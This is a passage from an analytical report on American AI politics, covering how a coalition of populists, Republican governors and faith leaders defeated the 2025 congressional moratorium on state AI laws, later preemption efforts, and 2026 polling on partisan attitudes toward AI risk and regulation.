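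The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska’s Pillen among 17 Republican governors to oppose congressional AI moratorium* (2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, admitted in June that she had voted for it without knowing the moratorium was in its 940 pages. She threatened to vote against the bill when it returned to the House unless the Senate removed the moratorium.

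Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but only if each provision affects federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal grants. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Opponents warned that states that kept regulating AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband expansion program, not just of $500 million in new money for AI.

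Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders on June 27 to drop the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led them, and many Republican-run states had AI laws they wanted to keep, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). The governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their powers, in a passage that Woolf quotes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Attorneys general from 40 states, 260 state lawmakers and the Heritage Foundation also objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

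### A deal that lasted one day

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. At the urging of Nashville's country music industry, her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws protecting children and performers. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a report that she hoped Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act in return.

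*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports critics' view that, despite the exemptions, states could still have lost the power to enforce any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have argued that age checks or voice-copying rules imposed such a burden. LawAI, a legal research group, warned in an analysis published on Sunday night that the text might not protect what Blackburn intended. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday.

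At eight that morning Mike Davis, a conservative activist and lawyer close to the Trump administration, phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Davis told listeners to call their senators and reject "AI amnesty" for the technology companies. Bannon says he then phoned Blackburn and told her that his audience loved her and that she did not have to compromise. Around 6 p.m. he announced on the air that she had changed her mind. She confirmed it two hours later, saying the deal could let the companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She then filed an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether.

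Opponents needed 51 votes, and the Democrats had 47. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul were already against the moratorium, Blackburn was the third Republican, and Susan Collins of Maine joined them that evening. The other 48 Republicans who voted to remove it, including Cruz, did so when it had probably already lost, so far fewer of them objected to it than the 99-1 result suggests. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing it, but *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* reports that he was voting against every amendment.

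### How much credit Bannon deserves

Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the result. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute said the two men's account was basically accurate. But Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to leave the deal.

All of these people had reasons to tell the story as they did. Bannon's standing depends on a reputation for getting his audience to act, and Van Beek's organization wants populist allies. A lobbyist who has just lost may prefer to blame a podcast rather than a badly drafted compromise, and a senator does not want to look as if she takes orders from a broadcaster. Davis's figures are also less impressive than they sound. He said 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, which would average about 170 contacts per Republican office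 if none had gone to Democrats.

The order of events is better evidence of why Blackburn changed her mind than anyone's account. Governors, attorneys general and parents had been objecting for weeks, but she made the deal anyway, and on Monday morning the moratorium seemed to have the votes. Something late on Sunday or on Monday must have changed her mind. LawAI's analysis gave her a reason to abandon the deal, and Bannon offered her political protection if she did. Both reached the Senate within hours of each other, so it is impossible to tell whether either would have been enough alone.

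Trump's silence helped as well. Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and its supporters hoped he would endorse it publicly during the night, which would have given Republicans a strong cue to vote for it. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral (Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)). Trump did stay neutral, but he may have had a simpler motive. He wanted the whole bill on his desk by July 4, and because it had passed the House by one vote, losing Greene's support could have defeated it.

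Bannon probably influenced when the moratorium collapsed, and perhaps whether it did, but other people had already made it vulnerable. The governors made it respectable for Trump supporters to oppose it, and country musicians and bereaved parents gave Blackburn something specific to defend. One of those parents was Megan Garcia of Florida, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

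None of this had much to do with superintelligence. Blackburn accepted a five-year ban when she thought it exempted laws protecting children and performers, even though it would have stopped states from regulating the most powerful models. Transformer called the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and said the Senate would probably have passed a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks. That is a guess, but Blackburn's acceptance of the five-year ban supports it.

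### Two letters from faith leaders

Religious leaders had written to Congress a week before the vote. On June 23, 2025, the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group on technology ethics, asked the leaders of both parties to remove the moratorium. Fourteen people and one organization signed. Most of the best-known signers were evangelicals, including Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Gabriel and Jeanette Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition. Abdullah Antepli, an imam at Duke University, and the two directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government also signed. Kim's signature was a notable change because his association had stayed neutral on global warming in 2006.

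Much of the signers' argument was about federalism. They wrote that people close to a community often know best what it needs, that the Founders meant states to share power, and that threatening to withhold broadband money was "coercion". They supported a strong federal framework as long as states could go further. They also wanted protection for children, for victims of fake pornographic images, and for workers whose employers manage them with secret algorithms. The signers did not mention whether AI might escape human control, and a conservative senator could agree with nearly all of their argument without having a view on that question.

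In November, 43 faith leaders sent Congress a second letter because Republicans were trying to revive preemption, Chow reported. It mostly repeated the first letter but added the 99-1 vote as an argument. At least 19 of the signers were rabbis. The new names also included Mat Staver, founder of the conservative Christian legal group Liberty Counsel; an editor at the Baptist ministry 9Marks; a vice president of a Catholic foundation; and the director of a Buddhist group. The list shows agreement across religions, but that may do little to persuade a Republican from a rural state, who is more likely to see Staver than a New York rabbi as one of his own.

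Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, published the November letter on its website. ARI's Chris MacKenzie told Chow that faith leaders have "a real impact" on members of Congress whose religion guides them, especially on the right. He may be right, but ARI benefits if lawmakers believe this claim.

Chow also describes a more direct route to lawmakers. Michael Toscano and Brad Littlejohn run the Faith Family Technology Network, a weekly meeting of religious leaders, policy writers and technologists. Its members circulated letters against preemption, talked privately with the team behind *War Room*, and set up a working group that shaped the final text of Hawley's bill on AI companions. If that account is accurate, religious and populist messengers were working together. Helping to write a bill is a more concrete form of influence than signing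 a letter, but Congress had not passed Hawley's bill.

### Preemption comes back

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by mid-November 2025 Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, which they hoped to put in the annual defense bill because Congress almost always passes it. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley, Paul, Sanders, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Governor Gavin Newsom of California among the opponents. Republican leaders left preemption out of the final bill in December. This was a less impressive win for the populists than the one in July, because a defense bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans could not have passed it without Democrats, who had their own objections.

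Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it found most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. He told them not to override state laws on child safety, the issue over which Blackburn had abandoned Cruz. The coalition had apparently influenced which laws the White House would exempt, but had not persuaded it to drop preemption.

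In 2026 the sponsors of preemption began offering federal rules in exchange for it. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). In September Cruz was negotiating another bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

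| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | New federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | None |
| Cruz-Blackburn deal, June 2025 | No enforcement for five years, with exemptions | None |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits of leading developers twice a year |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Federal law would override them | Duty to design against catastrophic risks; power to block unsafe models |

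Other House Democrats rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Companies would be able to go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model.

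In 14 months, Cruz went from offering nothing in return for preemption to discussing a power to stop a model's release. He wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which the signers of the Humans First letter had also asked Trump to address. But there is no evidence that they changed his mind. AI executives and employees were calling for a slower pace that month, and Cruz needed Democratic votes to pass any ordinary bill.

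### Republican states and their own laws

State lawmakers opposed the moratorium partly because it threatened laws they had already passed. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed AI-related protections for children when she heard about the moratorium. The Texas legislature meets only every other year, so it could not have responded until 2027. Paxton, a former teacher and school counselor, said "we don't beta-test on our kids", though she still wanted Texas to regulate lightly.

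Laws like these are not evidence that Bannon or the churches influenced Republican states. Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in 2024, before *War Room* had taken up the moratorium, and the musicians who wanted it had an obvious interest of their own. The influence may have run partly in the other direction, because Republican states' existing AI laws allowed Bannon to present the moratorium as an attack on conservative governors as well as Democratic ones in California and New York.

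National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* reports that Minnesota enacted a law, supported by the Minnesota Catholic Conference, requiring parental consent for children under 16 to open social media accounts. A bill to ban recreational chatbots for minors, which the state's Catholic bishops also backed, failed. Neither result shows whether the encyclical influenced lawmakers, because Minnesota's regular session ended a week before Leo released it.

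### Congress after the encyclical

Anthony Granado, a senior official at the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, regularly meets political leaders. After the encyclical, he told the Register that everyone he talked to was "excited about Pope Leo" and that "a lot of people are listening". Jason Adkins, who directs the Minnesota Catholic Conference, said the state's legislative staff had asked for a study group on the encyclical.

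Both men work to give the Church a voice in politics, and people who agree to meet a bishops' representative are likely to be polite about the pope. Granado named no lawmaker who had changed a vote or rewritten a bill. The request for a study group is better evidence, since it took the staff some time, but they could want to understand the encyclical without supporting its conclusions. Granado said only that he hoped the interest would "translate into action".

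Granado also saw Trump's 2026 executive order on testing powerful models as a turning point. He described a debate inside the White House and urged officials to listen to religious voices, but did not claim that the encyclical led to the order. Compliance is voluntary for developers, so the order falls well short of the legal frameworks and independent oversight that Leo asked for.

The bills that Granado and the Register discussed show that lawmakers' interest does not always produce a law. Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act has 76 cosponsors from both parties, more than enough to overcome a filibuster, but it has been stuck in the Senate since 2025. In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would require employers to report jobs lost to AI, a proposal similar to one Hawley had made at NatCon. The bill was still in the Senate when the Register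 wrote about it.

### Why blocking is easier than passing

Opponents had to win one vote in one chamber to remove the moratorium. Passing a law on powerful models would require committee approval, floor time, usually 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House, and the signature of a president who has said he does not want to rein AI in. Congress can defeat a bill at any of these stages by not acting on it.

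People can also join forces against a bill for incompatible reasons. Sanders wanted to keep Arkansas's powers, people in Nashville wanted to protect singers' voices, and Bannon wanted to stop four or five executives from controlling AI, but they could all support striking the same paragraph. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, said it was easy to agree "on what we don't want" and harder to say what people did want (AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*).

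The bill that Cruz and Klobuchar discussed in September 2026 could split this alliance. Someone mainly afraid of uncontrollable AI might accept losing some state laws in exchange for federal power to block dangerous models. A governor who had fought for states' rights would have reason to refuse that trade, as would the faith leaders who had asked Congress to strengthen state action rather than replace it. Conservatives who distrust federal regulators could object even if the bill left every state law in place.

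Congress can still pass a narrow law on AI. In the spring of 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which targets nonconsensual sexual images, including deepfakes, with support from both parties and Melania Trump. The victims were easy to sympathize with, and the law did not limit how powerful companies could make their models.

By early December 2026, the coalition of religious leaders, populists and Republican state officials had not secured a federal law on the most powerful models. Its largest effect on those models may have been indirect, through its opposition to the moratorium. The moratorium would have kept California and New York, both under Democratic control, from enforcing laws they enacted in late 2025, which require developers of such models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

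## Whether concern about AI divides by party

In 2026 polls, Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers to some questions about AI and were more than 20 points apart on others. The gap depended heavily on whether the pollster asked about AI in general, its dangers, its regulation, or the companies that make it.

### General unease

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that Republicans were at first more concerned than Democrats. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%.

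That gap closed mostly because Republicans became less worried. Their share fell by 9 points in two years, while the Democrats' share rose by 5. The Democrats' share had been rising since 2021, when it was 31%. The equal figures may therefore be temporary, and they don't show that AI will stay out of party politics. If both trends continued after June 2025, Democrats would now be the more worried party.

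Pew Research Center asked the question again in June 2026, and its *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) breaks down the answers by age. The share more concerned than excited rose from 47% to 55% among people under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Younger voters lean Democratic, so this hints that Democrats' concern did overtake Republicans'. The evidence is weak, because concern also rose slightly among people over 65.

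Other surveys from the summer of 2026 found little difference between the parties. In July the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from June and July, found that 36% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. The sample included 515 Republicans and 643 Democrats, so the 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. A 2025 Clearer Thinking study of 16 worries about AI found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Only spirituality and being a woman predicted concern to more than a negligible degree, and both effects were very modest.

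The parties differ more on particular harms. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for jobs, while 66% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans expected it to be bad for children's safety online. A speaker who warns about chatbots and children therefore starts with somewhat more agreement between the parties than one who warns about unemployment.

Republicans and Democrats also differ more on whether they like AI than on whether it worries them. According to *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), 53% of Republicans had a favorable view of AI in April 2026, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable one. A person can enjoy using a chatbot every day and still think the technology is risky for society.

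### Danger to humanity and the pace of development

Liberals have become much more likely to worry that AI will end humanity, the danger that safety researchers fear most, while conservatives' views have barely changed. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this worry. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

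Both parties include moderates, so the gap between liberals and conservatives is usually wider than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. A YouGov poll in early 2026 found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about any technology, not just AI, ending the human race.

A wider partisan gap appeared in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. Part of the difference from the Wisconsin survey must come from the wording, because someone mildly uneasy can call AI "somewhat" risky, but only people with strong fears will choose "very serious".

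Wording may not explain all of it, though. When Annenberg asked in the summer about AI's effect on the country, almost equal shares of Democrats (22%) and Republicans (19%) chose the strong answer "very negative". YouGov did its interviews from September 18 to 21, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown and Trump had dismissed the fears. A partisan gap in strong worry may have opened between July and September, but the two pollsters asked different questions, so their results can't establish that.

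Three other polls that fall found majorities worried about catastrophe:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.
- A Politico poll found that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.
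- A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 62% of registered voters worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future.

These national figures could hide a partisan gap. If Republicans made up 30% of Quinnipiac's sample, for example, the 25% of adults who were not concerned about human survival could include most of the Republicans. Quinnipiac's result on safety standards leaves less room for a gap, because only 9% of adults opposed making AI companies meet independent standards even if that slowed development. Even if all of those opponents were Republicans, they would make up less than a third of the Republicans surveyed.

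In a late September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), with similar shares in both parties.

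Democrats and Republicans agreed on the goal but differed by 22 points on whether the present pace was a problem. A majority of each party still thought it was. A Republican lawmaker who voted to slow AI down could claim to speak for a narrow majority of Republicans.

### Rules, and who should write them

Majorities of both parties also want more regulation. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans backed stricter government regulation in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll. When Annenberg asked in the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Most other Republicans said it had done about the right amount, and only 9% said too much.

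Support for regulation can still mean very different things. In Politico's May poll, *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), only 13% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. About three in four chose either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out. A voter who chose broad principles might be content with voluntary promises from OpenAI, so the combined figure is weak evidence of support for compulsory tests. Among Trump's voters, 42% said AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 42% said the opposite.

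A Fox News poll in May 2026 found even broader agreement. Asked whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public. Few people will choose innovation over public safety when the question mentions no downside to safety, so the result doesn't show support for any particular bill.

Republicans have moved most on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Annenberg found that opposition to new ones nearby rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans between early spring and summer 2026, and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both rounds, so a change in who took part can't explain much of the rise. Republican opposition grew even though Trump supports building data centers.

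They were less supportive of limiting construction everywhere. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese account of the Reuters/Ipsos poll, reports that 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans support such limits. People can object to a nearby data center without wanting to stop one in another state. Many opponents are also worried about electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

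Democrats wanted more AI regulation than Republicans did, but fewer of them trusted the government to carry it out. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The most likely explanation is that people took "the U.S." to mean the Trump administration, which had taken office two months earlier. When Pew asked about the European Union, 54% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans trusted it. If this explanation is right, the American figures should reverse under a Democratic president.

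By October 2026, a third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or not seriously at all.

Polls also differ on which level of government should be in charge. Annenberg offered two choices in early 2026, and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead, while only 15% wanted the states to. The other Republicans were mostly unsure. Fox News offered more choices in December 2025, and voters of all parties split among the industry (28%), the states (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). Neither result gives much support to the Republican governors who fought the moratorium on state laws, though respondents can want Washington to lead without wanting it to stop states from enforcing their own laws.

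### Views of the AI companies

Republicans have come to view several AI and tech companies more favorably than Democrats do. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks well-known firms by their reputation among Americans. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to The Washington Times (2026). Republicans also rated Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X higher than Democrats did.

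Anthropic was an exception, with a partisan gap of 1 point in its first year in the poll. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic had a smaller partisan gap than OpenAI and a better overall reputation, ranking 15th of the 100 companies while OpenAI ranked 68th.

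Populist critics such as Bannon do not want to see a growing gap in favor of the companies among Republicans. But many Americans do not know the executives he attacks. In early October 2026, 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei, according to *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group. The poll also found that Republicans liked Elon Musk (net favorability of +31) and disliked Mark Zuckerberg (-12).

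Republicans are warmer than Democrats toward OpenAI, but that doesn't mean they trust it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That group must include some Republicans, unless they were a very small part of the sample.

### Putting China in the question

Poll results on whether to slow AI development for safety or race ahead of China depend on how clearly the question presents falling behind as a consequence of slowing down. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that managed AI's risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of every group agreed, although Republicans were more willing than Democrats to favor rapid development. The careful option did not mention the United States falling behind, so respondents could choose it and still assume that America would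 win.

Goddard reports that Americans in Politico's September poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow AI development and possibly fall behind China to reduce the risk, even though most thought AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Quinnipiac's 86% support for safety standards came from a question that mentioned slower development but not China.

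The AP-NORC survey asked people to rate each goal separately, not to choose between them. Slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China highly important, far fewer than said the same of human control. The parties differed sharply on competition with other countries and on protecting the environment.

Annenberg's question on China is harder to interpret. Only 4% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats expected AI to have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China". Some respondents may have thought America would lose ground, and others that the rivalry would become more dangerous. Fox News asked more plainly in April whether AI helped or hurt American competitiveness, and 38% of voters said it helped, while 32% said it hurt.

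A Republican lawmaker could therefore support inspections of AI models without much fear of angering Republican voters, as long as the debate stayed on safety. Opponents would have a much better chance of turning those voters against inspections if they persuaded them that inspections would let China take the lead in AI.

### Which party people trust on AI

Polls have also differed on which party voters prefer on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which Republicans led by 2 points, within the margin of error. Other polls put Democrats slightly or clearly ahead.

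| Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, or neither and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | Not reported |
| *New York Times*/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | Not reported |
| AP-NORC, late September | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| Navigator Research, early October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

The polls differ mainly in whether people could easily decline to choose. In the Fox News poll, nearly everyone picked a party, and 84% of Republicans picked their own, so the question came close to measuring how people usually vote. When pollsters offered "neither", about four in ten chose it or said they were unsure. Navigator also asked about "Trump and Republicans" rather than Republicans alone, which may have reduced the party's support.

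Navigator found that fewer voters trusted neither party or were unsure on older issues than on AI, at 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. An NBC News poll in March had already found that 33% of voters considered both parties inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026).

Democrats may be gaining an advantage on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put them ahead on the issue in late September, partly because of support from independents. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also put them ahead that month. But Democrats led on most issues before the midterm elections, so their lead on AI may reflect voters' general preference for the party more than its AI proposals.

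### Trump's changing signals

Trump has been the most prominent source of elite cues for Republicans on AI, and for most of his second term he encouraged the industry. On September 14, 2026, days after warnings from inside the AI companies were widely reported, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports that he also argued the United States had to beat China. Rothschild described Trump's approach that week as "all-gas, no-brakes".

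Two weeks later he met AI executives in Washington and argued that their companies should "self-regulate". He announced that several developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. The agreements were voluntary and set no consequences for breaking them. He also signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Navigator found that 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about these events.

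On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

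Trump was much more consistent about AI policy than about whether AI is dangerous. Within ten weeks he called fears about AI a hoax, set up a task force, and accepted that AI had bad elements. Throughout that time he opposed binding rules that might slow American companies. By November, a Republican who followed him closely could admit to worrying about AI more easily than in mid-September, but had no more reason to support a law.

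### Before and after the "hoax" remark

The polls do not clearly show that Republicans became less concerned about AI after September 14, as they should have if they took their views on it directly from Trump. Rasmussen surveyed likely voters on September 16, 17 and 20, and 64% thought the government needed to regulate AI, compared with 61% in March. The change is too small to mean much, and opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats could cancel out in the national figure.

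The available figures by party come from different pollsters. Annenberg found in the summer that 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Reuters/Ipsos found in October that 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. Because the questions differ, the 3-point difference doesn't show that support rose, but the polls would probably have shown a collapse in Republican support for regulation.

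Navigator found that Republicans' views of AI became much more favorable between September and early October. The share with a favorable view rose from 47% to 54%, and the share with an unfavorable view fell from 48% to 39%, so net favorability rose from -1 to +15. Net figures make such changes look larger because a person who switches from unfavorable to favorable raises one share and lowers the other.

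Trump's remark and his meeting with the executives could explain the recovery, but October may simply have been a return to normal after a month of alarming news, since Republicans' net favorability had been +17 in December 2025. The people Navigator surveyed in October may also have differed a little from those it surveyed in September. A proper test would have required questioning the same Republicans just before and just after September 14.

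### Which parts have sorted

Only poll questions asked more than once can show whether opinion is becoming more divided by party. In the table, a positive number means that Democrats or liberals were more worried or critical, and a negative number means that Republicans or conservatives were.

| Question | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | -13 points, 2023 | +1 point, 2025 |
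| Worried that AI will end humanity, by ideology (YouGov) | -3 points, 2023 | +17 points, 2026 |
| OpenAI's reputation (Axios Harris) | +1 point, 2024 | +12 points, 2026 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative (Annenberg) | +7 points, early 2026 | +5 points, summer 2026 |
| Too little regulation (Annenberg) | +24 points, early 2026 | +22 points, summer 2026 |
| Opposed to data centers nearby (Annenberg) | +18 points, early 2026 | +15 points, summer 2026 |

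The most recent surveys show similar levels of general concern about AI among Republicans and Democrats. Republicans were once clearly more uneasy, but Democrats' concern has risen relative to Republicans' since 2023. Party figures from Pew's next survey would help show whether that shift has stopped or Democrats are becoming the more concerned party.

Fear of extinction from AI has begun to divide by ideology, because liberals have become more worried while conservatives' level of worry has not changed. Republicans have also come to view OpenAI and several other AI companies more favorably than Democrats do. The gap is narrow for Anthropic, which suggests that the divide does not extend to every AI company.

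The parties already differ by about 20 points on regulating AI, but Annenberg's figures show no growth in that gap during the first half of 2026, only a small decline well within sampling error. Republican opinion on AI also remains far from where it ended up on climate change, which only about one in five Republicans wanted the government to make a high priority. Most Republicans still want more AI regulation than there is now, at least when the question does not mention China.

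## Testing whether these messengers change minds about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether Americans take a warning about AI more seriously when it comes from a pope, a pastor or a conservative politician. Pollsters also don't seem to have questioned the same people about AI before and after *Magnifica Humanitas*, as researchers did about climate change with *Laudato Si'*. Several surveys are similar enough to be mistaken for such a test.

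### Surveys that left out the speaker's name

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans statements by five public figures, in random order and without saying who made them. Sixty percent agreed with Leo's statement that AI developers should cultivate "moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Hawley's that AI works against the working man. Fewer agreed with the statements by Altman (38%), Sacks (35%) and the investor Marc Andreessen (32%).

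Participants did not know who had said each statement, so these results measure only their responses to the words. The comparison between messages was also uneven, because Leo's sentence is so mild that most AI executives could sign it, while Hawley accuses AI of undermining America.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which they told each person about one congressional candidate, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and asked whether the position would make the person more or less likely to vote for that candidate. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, his voters turned against Republican candidates who wanted to override state AI laws, but in the states where he did worst, his voters favored such candidates.

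That experiment shows how a politician's position on AI changes voters' opinion of the politician. It doesn't test whether a politician can change voters' opinion of AI, which is the question about messengers. Toscano and Stone advise some skepticism about people's predictions of their own votes. Their publisher, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned against preemption.

The poll taken just after the encyclical also presented two of Leo's statements without naming him. YouGov (2026) reports that people who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with the statements at similar rates, so quoting him without naming him may work about equally well with both groups.

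### Polls from before and after the encyclical

Some organizations have presented surveys from before the encyclical as if they were reactions to it. The Herald-Star (2026), an Ohio newspaper, quotes the director of the Elon University Poll as saying that parts of the encyclical resonate with many Americans. The director cited a survey of North Carolinians from April, a month before Leo published the encyclical, so it could not have influenced their answers.

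The American Beliefs Study has the same problem, although it could serve as a baseline for later surveys. ACS Technologies, which sells management software to churches, surveyed 1,500 Americans in March 2026, 21% of them Catholic. According to Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026), Catholics strongly supported using AI for translation, newsletters and office work in parishes, but were less supportive when it seemed to replace human relationships. Respondents of all faiths thought AI was less likely to lie than politicians, lawyers or news anchors.

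ACS sells software to parishes, so it has an interest in finding that Catholics welcome such software. The published findings from its survey don't cover whether AI is dangerous or give results by party. With about 315 Catholics, the margin of error is around 5.5 points, and it would be nearer 8 for Catholic Republicans alone. Repeating the survey could show whether Catholics had become less favorable toward AI in parish offices, but it would reveal little about their views on loss of control. A Catholic University survey of nearly 5,000 Americans, conducted through Gallup, included several questions on AI and may make a better baseline.

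Two YouGov polls come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because both included a question about the pace of AI and the May 25 release fell between them. YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026) covers the earlier poll, of 1,549 people.

| Think AI is moving too fast | May 9–11 | May 29–June 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 71% | 65% |
| Democrats | 77% | 71% |
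| Independents | 69% | 59% |
| Republicans | 68% | 66% |

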